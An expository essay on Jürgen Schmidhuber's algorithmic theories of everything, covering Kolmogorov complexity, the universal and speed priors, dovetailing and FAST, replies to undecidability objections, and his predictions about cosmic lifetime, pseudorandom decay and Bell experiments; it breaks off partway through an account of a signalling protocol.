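# Jürgen Schmidhuber's computable universe: his algorithmic theories of everything and his view of intelligence in the cosmos

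## Why does Schmidhuber think that the universe is computed by a program?

Digital physics is a family of speculative proposals that the universe is the output of a computation. A finite list of rules, applied step by step to a finite starting state, would produce everything that ever happens. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on neural networks since the early 1990s, holds an unusually broad version of this view.

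Schmidhuber makes three claims that readers often conflate. The broadest is that one short program computes every possible universe, which is nearly a theorem if one accepts his definition of "possible". He also thinks that our universe has its own short program, which computes only our history. This second claim is a conjecture, and it depends on an assumption about probability that calculation cannot establish. He later added that this program is probably also fast, based on a different probability rule called the speed prior.

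The engineer Konrad Zuse proposed that the universe is computed thirty years before Schmidhuber did. According to Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, the machine Zuse built in Berlin in 1941 was the first program-controlled, general-purpose digital computer. In a paper of 1967 and a book of 1969, *Rechnender Raum* ("Calculating Space"), he suggested that the universe runs on something like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its state by a fixed rule from the states of its neighbours. This went against the long-held view that some physical laws are continuous. Zuse was still presenting the theory in his eighties, in the lecture *Discrete Mathematics and Rechnender Raum (Computing Space)* (1994). In a note to the web version of his essay, Schmidhuber (1999) credited Zuse as the first to suggest the idea seriously and mentioned similar ideas of the American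 computer scientist Ed Fredkin. He pointed out that neither had talked about computing *all* computable universes.

### Short programs and long strings

The argument starts with strings because one can write a computed history as a string of symbols. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program any other computer can run. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes such a machine output the string and halt. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near two million bits, because the program has to contain the whole record. The choice of universal machine matters little, because a fixed translation program, or compiler, lets one machine run another's programs and adds the same number of bits to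 each.

Few strings have low complexity, as counting proves. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits. A program more than 20 bits shorter than one of these strings has at most 979 bits, and there are only 2^980 − 1 programs that short, counting every length from zero up. Each program outputs at most one string, so the share of strings that have such a program is below 2^980 / 2^1000, or one in 1,048,576. There are uncountably many infinite strings but only countably many programs, so almost no infinite string has a program that outputs it.

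The same machinery yields a probability. Suppose that coin tosses supply the bits of the program. A particular program p of length |p| then comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), and the chance that the machine outputs a string s is

P(s) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that output s and halt.

This is the universal prior, or Solomonoff-Levin distribution. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. Otherwise the probabilities could add up to more than one. A 100-bit program contributes about a million times as much to the sum as a 120-bit program. By the coding theorem, the shortest programs for a string account for its probability up to a constant factor, so P(s) is roughly 2 to the power of minus the string's complexity.

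### The Great Programmer

In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), Schmidhuber begins by supposing that, long ago, a "Great Programmer" wrote a program that runs all possible universes on a big computer. He uses "possible" to mean computable, in the sense that each universe evolves in discrete time steps and a finite number of bits describes its state at any step. A universe's history is then a sequence of bit strings separated by commas, and the first string is its big bang.

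The Great Programmer is half a joke, and the argument requires very little of Him. He need not be clever or recognise the living things that appear in His universes. The computation can also take any length of time, because the inhabitants of a universe run on local time and cannot notice how many instructions the computer executes between two of their moments. Some universes will contain a Great Programmer of their own who runs all universes again, so there are infinite chains of them. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has since proved in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024) that a computable universe containing a universal computer can run a simulation of itself, including its simulators.

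Schmidhuber's program runs all the others by dovetailing, which means running them in turns. It cannot run them one after another, because some never stop, and the first of those would block the rest forever. It lists the programs by length, and alphabetically within each length. Program 1 gets every second step of the computer, program 2 gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. Program number k then executes its n-th instruction at step 2^(k−1) × (2n − 1). For instance, program 10 executes its thousandth instruction at step 1,023,488. The delays double with each place on the list, but every one of them is finite, so the computer eventually computes every time step of every computable universe.

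The dovetailing program is very short. It needs a routine that lists programs, a routine that interprets them and a rule for taking turns. By contrast, a program that computes only one arbitrarily chosen universe will be about as long as that universe's history, because the counting argument shows that almost every history is incompressible. Computing every universe therefore takes far less information than computing one arbitrary universe, and Schmidhuber finds the larger set-up more attractive because it is simpler.

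Schmidhuber's idea implies many worlds without further assumptions. In the physicist Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome that the theory allows occurs, each in its own branch of the world. The Great Programmer gets the same variety without any branching. Many of His programs have outputs that agree for a while and then differ, because they contain different noise. To an inhabitant, this looks like a world that splits. The essay passes quickly over one difference from Everett. Everett's branches all belong to one wave function and obey one set of laws, whereas the Great Programmer's list also includes worlds with every other kind of computable law.

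Schmidhuber needs a further argument to show that our own universe has a short program, and he starts from its history so far, which is highly regular. Electrons all appear to behave alike, and dropped bread falls to the floor. Even the noise in physics is compressible to a degree, because its outcomes are not equally likely, and a good code uses few bits for probable events and many for improbable ones. (A thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 take about 81 bits on average, not 1,000.) A fairly short program could therefore have produced the history up to now. Countless long programs could have produced the same history but would continue it differently. The universal prior gives short programs most of the weight, so Schmidhuber concludes that the algorithm behind our universe is short. If he is right, the future will stay at least partly predictable.

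Schmidhuber's argument depends entirely on the prior, which he introduces as the "obvious candidate" and does little more to defend in the essay. Giving equal probability to every possible *history* instead would lead to the opposite conclusion: almost all continuations of our past would be noise, and the regularity we have seen would be no guide to anything. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, has offered a reason to prefer Schmidhuber's choice. His *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2010) gives equal probability to every *program* up to some large length L. Adding unread junk to the end of a program of length l doesn't change what it does, and there are about 2^(L−l) ways to fill the remaining space. So simple universes have vastly more programs than complicated ones, even though nobody built in a preference for simplicity. I don't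 think this settles the dispute, which is over whether to count programs or histories, because counting programs makes sense only if the world has a program.

### Are all universes really cheaper than one?

A program that computes every universe can be much shorter than one that computes a single arbitrary universe, but the essay itself holds that ours is not arbitrary. Hutter guesses that ten pages of code, some 20,000 bytes, would simulate the standard model of particle physics together with gravity, and that the shortest such program might be a tenth of that size. A dovetailer, which runs every program, saves almost no code compared with a program of 2,000 bytes. Our universe could still need a long program if that program had to list the random events that the laws do not fix. If those events are truly random, the list is far longer than the laws, and computing every possible version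 of the events avoids having to include it. If a short program generates them, there is no long list to avoid. Computing everything therefore saves code only to the extent that our universe contains true noise, and Schmidhuber's other claim, that our universe has a short program, implies that it contains very little. The two claims are consistent, but the more one believes that our universe has a short program, the less reason program length gives to suppose that all the others are computed too.

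A few lines of code can print all 1,000-bit strings in order, but picking out one of them still takes about 1,000 bits, because its position number is that long. The information that identifies the string is in that number instead of the program. Schmidhuber (2002) came close to saying this in *Zuse's thesis web site*, a post to a mailing list. After a reader raised the dovetailer, he changed his text to state that, if Zuse is right, we already know at least one algorithm that computes our universe "(and several others)". Nobody can use that algorithm to predict events in our universe, such as an eclipse.

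Hutter turns this complaint into a measure. His extreme case is the string made by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, and so on). Any finite history of the universe, coded in bits, occurs somewhere in it. The program that prints this string is even shorter than the dovetailer, and if a theory of everything only had to contain our universe, it would be a perfect one. But it predicts nothing until someone specifies where our history sits in the string, which requires writing out the history.

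Hutter therefore splits a complete theory into two programs. One, q, generates the universe. The other, s, extracts from that universe what a particular observer sees, for which he suggests thinking of a video camera at some place and time. Among all pairs that reproduce the observations made so far, one should choose the pair with the smallest total

Length(q) + Length(s).

For the number string, q is tiny but s contains a full copy of the universe, so the theory drops from the best to the worst. For Schmidhuber's dovetailer, s must contain the program of our universe so that the observer knows which of the many outputs to look at. The total is then a constant number of bits more than for the ordinary physical theory, so the dovetailer can never beat the best theory physicists find, but it is never much worse. Hutter sees one philosophical advantage in the dovetailer, which is that a theory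 that includes all computable worlds is a safer bet than a specific theory that may fail tomorrow.

By the same measure, a large universe counts little against a theory, because locating an observer in it takes few bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Three more bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 pick out one person among seven billion. The total is 111 bits, or 14 bytes, which is trivial if the larger universe makes the laws simpler. Hutter applies the same test to the move from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred astronomy. The observer's program became longer, because it now had to convert positions into what someone on a moving planet sees, but the change was an improvement if the laws became shorter by more than that.

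### Must the universe be computable?

All of this presupposes that the universe has a program. Schmidhuber's two conditions, discrete time and finitely describable states, do not guarantee one. Suppose a world's state at step n is 1 if the n-th program on his list eventually halts and 0 if it does not. Its time is discrete and each state takes a single bit, yet Alan Turing's theorem on the halting problem implies that no program computes its history. Excluding such worlds requires a further condition on how each state arises from the last. Copeland and colleagues report that Robin Gandy argued that every discrete deterministic physical system is computable, given certain physical bounds.

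Any finite history is trivially computable, because a program can contain the whole history and print it. The assumption that the universe is computable therefore rules something out only if the universe's history is infinite, or if one also assumes, as Schmidhuber does, that the program is short.

Continuous space and time seem hard to reconcile with a universe computed by a program, because a single real number can hold infinitely many bits. Hutter replies that one can describe a continuous world of tiny balls exactly by listing, for each point with rational coordinates, whether a ball occupies it. He adds that the spaces in established physical theories all permit some listing of this kind. This reduces the description to one infinite string, but it does not show that a program generates the string, and most infinite strings have no program that generates them.

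Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) raise a more radical objection in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, arguing that the universe cannot be a computation at all. They picture a finished theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, with axioms and mechanical rules of inference from which spacetime follows. Such a system would be consistent and able to express arithmetic, so by Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, some true sentences in its language cannot be proved within it. They take these sentences to correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They also draw on Alfred Tarski's theorem that such a system cannot define its own truth, and Gregory Chaitin's theorem on complexity. To account for the unprovable facts, they add an external "truth predicate", whose axioms no algorithm can list, and hold that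 nature realises it. Any simulation is an algorithm and would leave this part out, so they conclude that our universe is "definitely not a simulation", which would also rule it out as one of the universes computed by Schmidhuber's Great Programmer.

The argument goes wrong when it moves from unprovable sentences to physical facts. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025) responds with the example of John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever settle down. Yet computing the next generation takes one pass over the grid and doesn't require knowing the pattern's long-run fate. Undecidability limits what an observer can prove or predict about the process. It would stop the process itself,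 Redden argues, only if nature needed the answer to an undecidable question to get from one state to the next, and no one has found a physical process like that. Likewise, nobody can determine whether many of the programs on the Great Programmer's list will halt, but the dovetailer still runs the next instruction of each.

The record of a finite computation, written out line by line, is a proof of its result. If finitely many steps produce the state of a black hole at a given moment, a system strong enough for arithmetic can prove what that state is. The sentences it cannot prove are general ones, about what happens at *all* times or for *every* input. The computer scientist Vladik Kreinovich had already drawn this distinction in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics* (2008). He wrote that designers of a theory of everything want to predict particular events,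 whereas Gödel's theorem bears on general statements. So Faizal and his co-authors can count black-hole states among the unprovable facts only if they already assume that no computation produces them.

Their other arguments are weaker than they seem. Chaitin's theorem shows that, beyond some limit, a formal system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity exceeds that limit. They read this as making every sufficiently complex sentence undecidable, but plenty of very complex sentences have trivial proofs, such as the sentence that some long random string is equal to itself. They also cite real undecidability results from physics, such as the proof that no algorithm can decide for every quantum material whether it has an energy gap above its lowest state. That result concerns idealised, infinitely large materials. For a finite block with a finite number of quantum states, a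 computer can calculate the energy levels to any desired precision, given enough time.

Published reactions disagree about the non-algorithmic ingredient. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, is sympathetic, and asks the four physicists to state openly that "non-algorithmic understanding" belongs to nature itself and is not special to human minds. Smith and Stocks, in a critical reply of January 2026, accept that the undecidability results are profound, but think that making such understanding the ultimate description means leaving physics for "something closer to theology or poetry". Khan's request seems to me to expose the difficulty more than resolve it. If nature contains a non-computable element, then no program computes nature, but that is what the argument was supposed to show.

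Other authors draw more modest lessons from Gödel. Kiefer (2024), in *Gödel's Undecidability Theorems and the Search for a Theory of Everything*, concludes that physicists could recognise a final theory as final only if spacetime is fundamentally discrete. Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, sees no obstacle even to axiomatising particular physical theories, since physicists can adopt other axioms if a theorem they want is unprovable. Both conclusions concern theories and the people who hold them, so the universe could still run on a program that its inhabitants never identify.

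Faizal and his co-authors rely here on the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians see truths that no algorithm can reach. Schmidhuber briefly addressed this point near the end of his 1997 essay. He remarks that people in a computable universe sometimes talk about incomputable things, such as the probability that a random program halts. Their talk consists of sound waves and brain activity, which are computable even when their subject is not. For the Lucas-Penrose argument to work, mathematicians must not only discuss an unprovable sentence but reliably *know* that it is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that too.

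A laboratory experiment would be a better test of computability. Wolpert observes that nobody has ever proposed an experiment that fully specifies the starting state of a closed system and then measures a later property that could not, in theory, have been computed beforehand. He adds that nobody can measure the properties of physical systems that are known to be undecidable. An experiment of the kind he describes would count heavily against Schmidhuber's view, though the evidence would still be indirect, because any finite table of results has a program that prints it.

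## Which universe should we expect to find ourselves in?

Physicists usually take a theory of everything to be a set of equations. Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), uses the phrase for a probability distribution over the complete histories of universes. The distribution is a prior, meaning that it gives each history x a probability P(x) before anyone takes an observation into account. The first observation is that you exist. Histories that do not contain you drop out, and the others keep their proportions:

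P(x, given that you exist) = P(x) / the sum of P(z) over all histories z that contain you.

The sum is the same for every x, so if two histories both contain you and one has twice the prior probability of the other, you are twice as likely to be living in the more probable one.

The formula counts a universe once, however many copies of you live in it. In *Parallel Universes* (2003), the physicist Max Tegmark instead makes predictions from the fraction of observers with your past who will see each outcome, so the number of copies matters. Schmidhuber gives no argument for ignoring that number.

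### Histories that a program may revise

The 1997 essay considered only computable universes, but the 2000 report also includes some that are not computable. A history is formally describable if some finite program writes it, and nothing else, while changing each bit of its output at most finitely many times. The program may run forever, and nobody needs to be able to tell when a bit has reached its final value. The world described earlier, whose states record which programs halt, is describable but not computable. A program can write 0 for every state, run all programs in turns, and change the n-th state to 1 if the n-th program halts, so each bit changes at most once.

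Schmidhuber asks something similar of the prior: some program must approximate P ever more closely. From this he derives his main result, that any universe without a short description has a low probability. To see why, divide a line of length 1 into segments, one for each history, and make each segment as long as the history's probability. Pointing to a place inside a segment of length 1/1,000 takes only about ten binary digits. A probable history therefore always has a short description, which consists of a program for P and the digits that point to the right segment. For one important class of priors he proves bounds on both sides. If the shortest description of x has K bits, then

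2^(−K) < P(x) ≤ c × K² × 2^(−K),

where c is the same for all histories. When K is 1,000, the factor K² raises the upper bound only from about 2^(−1000) to 2^(−980).

A describable prior can give half its weight to one extremely complicated universe, but the program for P must then be about as long as the description of that universe. The theorem absorbs the program's length into a constant, so it makes complicated universes improbable only if the prior is itself simple, which is a stronger assumption than describability.

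Complicated histories can also be probable as a group even though each is improbable. For example, a 20-bit program could read coin tosses forever and copy them into its output. Any single infinite output has probability zero, but together the outputs have probability 2^(−20), about one in a million. Schmidhuber therefore concedes that an observer has some chance of being in a maximally complex universe.

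The concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. Suppose that a program of L bits computes the laws of physics and reads a coin toss wherever quantum theory leaves an outcome open. A second program replaces the tosses with pseudorandom bits, which look random but come from a short deterministic routine, as the digits of pi do. If the routine adds 100 bits, the universal prior gives the truly noisy universes, taken together, 2^100 times the weight of the pseudorandom one. So the universal prior favors simple laws, but it gives no reason to expect that a short program generates the noise.

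### Four priors

The more freely a program may revise its output, the shorter some descriptions can be. Chaitin's number Omega is the probability that a program made of coin tosses halts. A program that may never revise its output needs about a million bits to print the first million binary digits of Omega. A program that may increase a number it has already written needs only a few dozen bits beyond a fixed minimum. It runs all programs in turns and adds 2^(−l) to a running total whenever a program of length l halts. The total only rises, and each digit eventually stops changing. Unrestricted revision drastically shortens the descriptions of some other strings.

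Each kind of program has its own prior, and the more permissive ones give such strings far more weight.

| Prior | What its programs may do to output they have written | Schmidhuber's difficulty with it |
|---|---|---|
| Most permissive | Change any bit, finitely often | No program can decide which outputs will ever settle, or even approximate the prior |
| Cumulatively enumerable | Change it only so that the output, read as a binary fraction, rises | Inhabitants may have no way of finding the short program behind apparent noise |
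| Universal prior | Nothing | No program can calculate it exactly, and it ignores running time |
| Speed prior | Nothing, and slow programs lose weight | He considers it the most plausible |

The group just below the top, all the priors that some program can approximate, has no best member that could serve as a compromise. Hutter proved for the report that for any such prior, another one gives some histories more weight by an unlimited factor.

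Schmidhuber chooses a prior at the other end of the range because of computing time. The histories that the upper two priors favour but the universal prior does not are exactly those that take immense time to compute. The time needed to settle the first n digits of Omega, for example, grows faster than any computable function of n.

### FAST and the speed prior

Programs that compute everything can differ greatly in speed. One that simply lists all bit strings in order of length reaches a row of 50 ones only after writing more than 10^15 other strings. The dovetailer of the 1997 essay reaches such a row sooner, but it gives each program half as much time as the one before, so programs far down its list run very slowly. If every bit string counts as a program, the 10-bit programs occupy places 1,023 to 2,046, and the dovetailer slows even the first of them by a factor of 2^1023.

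FAST, which Schmidhuber adapted from a search method by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, instead allocates time by program length. It works in phases i = 1, 2, 3, .... In phase i, it runs every program of length l up to i for 2^(i−l) steps, starting afresh each time. In phase 3, for example, one-bit programs get four steps, two-bit programs two and three-bit programs one. Each phase takes about twice as long as the last, so the repeated work only roughly doubles the total time. A 10-bit program takes about 2,000 times as long to finish as it would alone. This factor doesn't grow with the length of the history, so FAST computes every computable universe as quickly as that universe's fastest program, up to a constant factor.

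A program of length l that needs t steps first finishes in phase l + log₂ t, rounded up. The smallest value of l + log₂ t among all programs that output a string is the string's Levin complexity, or Kt.

Schmidhuber then adds a postulate. Everything that FAST cannot compute within time t should have a total prior probability proportional to 1/t. As each phase takes twice as long as the one before, it should have half the probability. This leads to the speed prior, which he also presented separately in *The Speed Prior* (2002):

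S(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−l) over the programs whose output in phase i begins with x).

Length enters this formula twice. A long program first finishes in a later phase, and it also has less weight within that phase. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, worked out the combined effect: up to a constant factor, a program contributes 2^(−2l)/t. They also proposed a variant that counts length once, with weight 2^(−l)/t. Two programs for the same history show how much the choice matters:

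| | Program A | Program B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length l | 10 bits | 20 bits | |
| Running time t | 2^30 steps | 2^5 steps | |
| Universal prior, 2^(−l) | 2^(−10) | 2^(−20) | A ahead by 1,024 to 1 |
| Speed prior, 2^(−2l)/t | 2^(−50) | 2^(−45) | B ahead by 32 to 1 |
| Variant, 2^(−l)/t | 2^(−40) | 2^(−25) | B ahead by 32,768 to 1 |

The two speed priors also treat noise differently. After n coin tosses, the noisy physics program has 2^n possible histories, each of which needs L + n bits of input. Under Schmidhuber's prior, their combined weight is 2^n × 2^(−2(L+n))/t, or 2^(−2L−n)/t, which halves with every toss even if t stays the same. The 100-bit pseudorandom routine reduces a universe's weight by a factor of 2^200, regardless of the number of tosses. If it runs about as fast, the pseudorandom universe outweighs all the noisy ones together after some 200 tosses. Under the variant,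 the combined weight of the noisy histories is 2^(−L)/t however many tosses there are, so they always outweigh the pseudorandom universe by about 2^100 to 1. Schmidhuber's case against true randomness therefore depends on counting length twice, since a penalty on slow programs is not enough by itself.

Read literally, his postulate does favour the double count. Filan and colleagues show that their variant also obeys a 1/t rule, but with t as the running time of the fastest single program. A program that contains n random bits can print them in about n steps. FAST needs about 2^n steps to reach them all, because it also has to run all the alternatives. Measured by FAST's running time, the variant gives noise much more weight than the postulate allows. The treatment of randomness therefore depends on whether t is the time needed to compute one universe or the whole collection.

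### How well do speed priors predict?

An observer of part of a history can use a speed prior to guess the next bit. Schmidhuber proved that, as the history grows, the share of the weight held by programs slower than the fastest one by an ever-increasing factor approaches zero. He therefore recommends predicting the continuation with the smallest Kt. His proof does not show how many mistakes such a predictor makes when the data come from some other source.

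Filan and colleagues gave the first answers. Both priors make only about log n errors, up to a constant factor, in the first n bits of a deterministic sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. The variant also works when the source is random, provided that a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time. In that case, the variant's expected number of errors exceeds that of a predictor given the true probabilities by at most the order of √(n log n). For Schmidhuber's own prior, they found no useful bound in the random case, and they suspect that no bound like the variant's holds. That fits the calculation about noise, since a prior that gives true randomness almost no weight may adapt badly to it.

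A computer can calculate a speed prior to any desired accuracy, though it may take a very long time. This is the main practical advantage over the universal prior. Filan and colleagues' general method for Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time, with a leading factor of 2^(2n) for n bits of data, or about 10^60 when n is 100. For the variant, the bound is doubly exponential. They also proved that neither prior has a polynomial-time method that works for all strings. If one existed, a program could use it to generate a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the prior assigns a lower probability. Because the program would run in polynomial time, a predictor using the prior should make only about log n errors on the sequence, yet it would be wrong on every bit.

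If a sequence can be computed in polynomial time, Schmidhuber's prior can predict its next bit in polynomial time, while the bound for the variant is exponential. The variant has better guarantees on random data, though it is harder to compute. Filan and colleagues left open whether the error bounds can be improved and how far the true computing times fall below their upper limits.

### Why should a creator save time?

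In Schmidhuber's 1997 essay, the Great Programmer does not worry about computation time, but three years later Schmidhuber argues that it determines which universe the inhabitants should expect to live in. A creator who drew one universe from a prior would need a source of true randomness, and random strings have no compact explanation. Running every program avoids this problem, but then the computing resources they require matter. Schmidhuber writes that he would choose FAST if he were a Great Programmer with large but limited resources. Perhaps we are an accidental by-product of someone's search for a solution to another problem, and people are less inclined to begin a search the more resources it requires.

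These considerations make FAST a sensible choice, but they do not yield a probability. If FAST runs forever, it eventually computes slow universes as well as fast ones. To get the speed prior, we have to assume that the run may stop and that each phase is half as likely as the one before. If each phase were instead 1/√2 (about 71%) as likely as the last, a program's weight would be 2^(−1.5l)/√t, and program A would outweigh program B by almost 6 to 1. The limits of computability give no reason to prefer one half to 71%. The 1/t rule is a guess about the creator's computing resources, and Schmidhuber presents it as a postulate.

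Schmidhuber argues that if an inhabitant builds a computer and runs FAST on it, the nested simulation need not be much slower than the original. If the time needed to compute the n-th step of the inhabitant's universe grows only in proportion to n, the nested simulation can be as fast as the outer one up to a constant factor. In this sense, a Great Programmer would have no advantage over some of the programmers inside His universes.

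The constant slowdown compounds at every level, however. Suppose that each simulation runs 1,000 times slower than the universe around it. When the outermost universe has gone through 10^60 steps, the simulation twenty levels down has completed one. A chain of simulators can grow without limit, but at any moment it has only finitely many active levels. Similarly, if the inner copy in Wolpert's self-simulating universe runs slower than the original, it falls further and further behind. Speed priors therefore give little weight to deeply nested copies of our history. A program that computes an outer universe and then picks out a simulation within it usually takes longer than one that computes the simulated history directly, and it cannot be shorter than the shortest program for that history.

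It is also doubtful whether our universe could host an unlimited chain. Wolpert's proof and Schmidhuber's nested FAST both need a universal computer inside the universe. Tegmark (2007) points out in *The Mathematical Universe* that our universe appears to lack the unlimited storage and time that universal computation requires.

### Tegmark's mathematical universes

Tegmark believes that mathematical existence and physical existence are the same, so every mathematical structure (a set of abstract entities with relations between them) is a real universe, and ours is one of them. Schmidhuber replies that his approach covers this collection in a certain sense, since one program can list the provable theorems of every set of axioms. The reverse also holds, because number theory can encode every computation.

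Schmidhuber and Tegmark disagree about whether a program has to run for a universe to exist. Tegmark argues that a computer need only describe the universe. Seen from outside, spacetime is a four-dimensional object that contains its whole history, and the computer could simply store it. If a complete description fits on a memory stick, he finds it absurd that the stick's existence should affect whether the universe is real. On this view, the universal prior still makes sense because descriptions have lengths, but the speed prior loses its justification because a universe that nobody has to compute takes no computing time.

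Schmidhuber's main objection is that Tegmark, in a 1998 paper, gave all mathematical structures equal statistical weight, which is impossible because there are infinitely many of them. If each had a probability of one in a trillion, the total would pass 1 after a trillion and one structures, and if each had probability zero, the total would be zero.

Tegmark's later papers come much closer to Schmidhuber's view. *Parallel Universes* illustrates the difficulty with whole numbers. Half of them are even if one counts in the usual order, but the share approaches 100% if one sorts them alphabetically, as 1, 10, 100 and so on. In the same paper, Tegmark considers giving a structure the weight 2^(−n) if its shortest specification has n bits. This gives equal weight to infinite bit strings rather than to structures, because a share of 2^(−n) of all such strings begins with those n bits. In 2007 Tegmark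 called this the most obvious measure for a collection restricted to structures whose relations a program can compute in finitely many steps, and noted that Schmidhuber advocates the analogous measure for programs. The restricted collection has countably many members and excludes the world that records which programs halt, although Schmidhuber's definition of describability admits that world.

Tegmark's major remaining concern is that the weights depend on how one writes structures as bit strings. In one of his examples, two equivalent definitions of Boolean algebra, the logic of true and false, take 72 bits and 16 bits. Choosing the shorter definition settles that case, but its length still depends on the coding scheme, and he sees no obvious candidate for the right one. Schmidhuber has the same difficulty with the choice of universal machine. The constant that a change of machine adds becomes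 negligible as strings get longer, but it can reverse a comparison between two particular programs. If another machine needed three more bits for program B, the speed prior would favour program A by 2 to 1.

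## Does physics fit a short and fast program?

The speed prior favours universes whose programs are short and fast. Schmidhuber uses it to predict that our universe is unlikely to last many times longer than it already has, that events that look random, such as radioactive decays, follow a hidden rule, and that large quantum computers will never work well. These predictions mostly test the claim that our universe has a *fast* program. If some of them failed, our universe could still have a short but slow program. No experiment bears on the claim that one short program computes all universes.

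### How long will the universe last?

Each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the one before and has half the prior probability. If the current phase is just long enough to compute our history so far, the chance that the history continues into the next phase is at most one half, and each further phase halves that bound. Schmidhuber concludes that the universe has a probability of at most 2^(−n) of lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far. For n = 3, the universe, now 13.8 billion years old, has at most a 12.5% chance of reaching an age of 110.4 billion years.

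Converting computing time to age assumes that every year takes about equally long to compute. If later years take longer, perhaps because an expanding universe contains more to compute, the odds get worse. If total computing time grows with the square of the universe's age, for example, eight times the age takes 64 times the computation, and the chance drops to 1 in 64. Schmidhuber allows one exception to the bound, which fails if the universe is still young and its first stages take far more computation than the rest will. The bound also depends on his postulate about the phases. If each phase were 1/√2 times as likely as the last, the limit for n = 3 would be about 35%.

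In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published an argument that gives the same odds without assuming that a program computes the universe. If the present is a random moment in the universe's lifetime, it has a one in eight chance of falling in the first eighth. Schmidhuber admits that nobody can verify his prediction. Even verifying it would hardly distinguish a computed universe from any other.

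### Is radioactive decay pseudorandom?

Physicists can calculate how likely a free neutron is to decay in the next minute, but not when a particular neutron will decay. Most regard the moment as truly random. Schmidhuber predicts that a pseudorandom generator in the universe's program determines the moment, and that the same generator may link the decays of widely separated neutrons. His speed prior favours such a generator over true noise. He expects the generator to be simple but not trivial, because a universe with too obvious a pattern might be too simple for minds like ours to evolve.

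In 2000 he suggested that nobody had found such a pattern mainly because nobody had looked systematically. Since then, several groups have tested the output of quantum devices, but for signs that no program could have produced it. In 2010 Cristian Calude and colleagues compared strings of 2^32 bits, or about 4.3 billion, from quantum devices with strings from commercial software and from the digits of pi. In one test, they used the bits to choose trial numbers for a method that detects whether a number is prime, to see whether quantum bits exposed non-primes sooner. They reported differences and took them as evidence that the quantum bits were incomputable. But a slight bias in a device can also make its output differ from the digits of pi, and a program can imitate a bias. In 2018 Alastair Abbott, Calude and colleagues ran similar tests on another quantum device and found no strong advantage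 over pseudorandom generators. That result is compatible with Schmidhuber's view, but also with true randomness, since good generators are built to pass such tests.

No finite test can settle the question. Every finite record has a program that prints it, so no record can prove that nature is incomputable. Failing to find a pattern also proves little, since a generator's output can look as random as the digits of pi. Gaps in the data make the search harder. The sequence 1, 2, 3, ..., 100 is easy to continue, but not if only 7, 19, 54 and 57 survive. Even with complete data, testing every 100-bit generator at a billion billion tries per second would take about 40,000 years, and each further bit doubles the time.

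In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) accepts that the prediction can be verified, but that searching without success for any fixed period need not refute it. A short program that correctly predicted the times of future decays would be overwhelming evidence for his view. Failed searches rule out only the simplest generators.

### What does Bell's inequality rule out?

A theorem that the physicist John Bell published in 1964 also constrains any hidden rule for quantum events. Suppose a source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who is far away. Each tosses a coin to choose between two measurements, called 0 and 1, and each measurement gives the result 0 or 1. They score a point if their results agree, unless both chose measurement 1, in which case they score only if the results differ.

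Particles with prearranged answers cannot score for every combination of choices. To score whenever at least one person chooses measurement 0, all four answers must be the same, so the particles lose when both people choose 1. The best possible average is therefore three points in four rounds, or 75%. Quantum theory predicts about 85% for suitably prepared pairs of particles, which physicists call entangled. Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016) write in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* that, after three experiments in 2015, physicists are almost certain that nature exceeds Bell's limit.

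A deterministic program can still produce a score of 85% if it lets Bob's result depend on Alice's choice. The distance between them doesn't prevent this, because both are data in the same computation on the Great Programmer's computer. In 2000, Schmidhuber suggested that experiments with entangled particles might contain a "nonlocal algorithmic regularity" of this kind. Such a dependence need not let Alice send messages. In Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum theory, distant particles influence each other, but nobody can use this influence to communicate because the starting conditions are random and unknowable.

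Bendersky and colleagues prove that the influence cannot remain hidden if an algorithm produces the results and the experimenters know an upper limit on its running time. Let B(x, y, n) be Bob's result in round n when Alice chooses measurement x and he chooses y. If Bob knew this rule, he could look for a y that makes B(0, y, n) differ from B(1, y, n). He could then tell from his result what Alice had chosen. He doesn't know the rule at the start, so he and Alice mix two kinds of rounds.

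In a *learning round*, both make choices they agreed on beforehand, so Bob knows x as well as y. He works through a list of all programs that run within the time limit and adopts the first one that reproduces every result so far. When a new result contradicts it, he moves to the next program that fits. The correct rule is on the list, so he makes only finitely many wrong guesses, although he can never be certain that he has made the last one.

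In a *signalling round*, Alice's choice is one bit of her message. Bob uses his current guess to choose a measurement that should reveal the bit. They repeat every bit in infinitely many rounds, so a few early mistakes do no lasting harm.

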